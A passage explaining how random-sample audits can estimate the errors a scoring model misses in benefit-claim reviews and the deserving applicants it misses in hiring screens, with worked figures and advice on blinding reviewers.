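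In the benefit example, staff find 400 errors in the 2,000 claims they review each year and miss 4,600 in the other 98,000. If they also reviewed 200 of the others at random each year, after five years they would have checked 1,000 and found about 47 errors. If the claims and the model had stayed much the same, the department could estimate that it misses between 3,300 and 5,900 errors a year, and that its recall, the share of all errors that staff find, is between 6% and 11%. The true figure is 8%.

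An auditor should mix randomly selected claims with the flagged ones and hide the scores from reviewers, who may check a claim less carefully if they know it was selected at random. The department should tell the randomly selected claimants that they were chosen at random, so they don't think they are under suspicion. It should also keep paying them during the check.

An employer can use the same method without contacting anyone. Suppose a recruiter reads 50 of 1,000 applications and invites eight people to interview. The employer then asks recruiters to read 95 of the 950 unread applications without seeing the scores. If they would have invited four of those applicants, about 40 of the 950 probably deserved an interview. The sample is small, so the real number could be from about 10 to 100. The method also measures only what recruiters think of an application, not how well the person would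 do the job.
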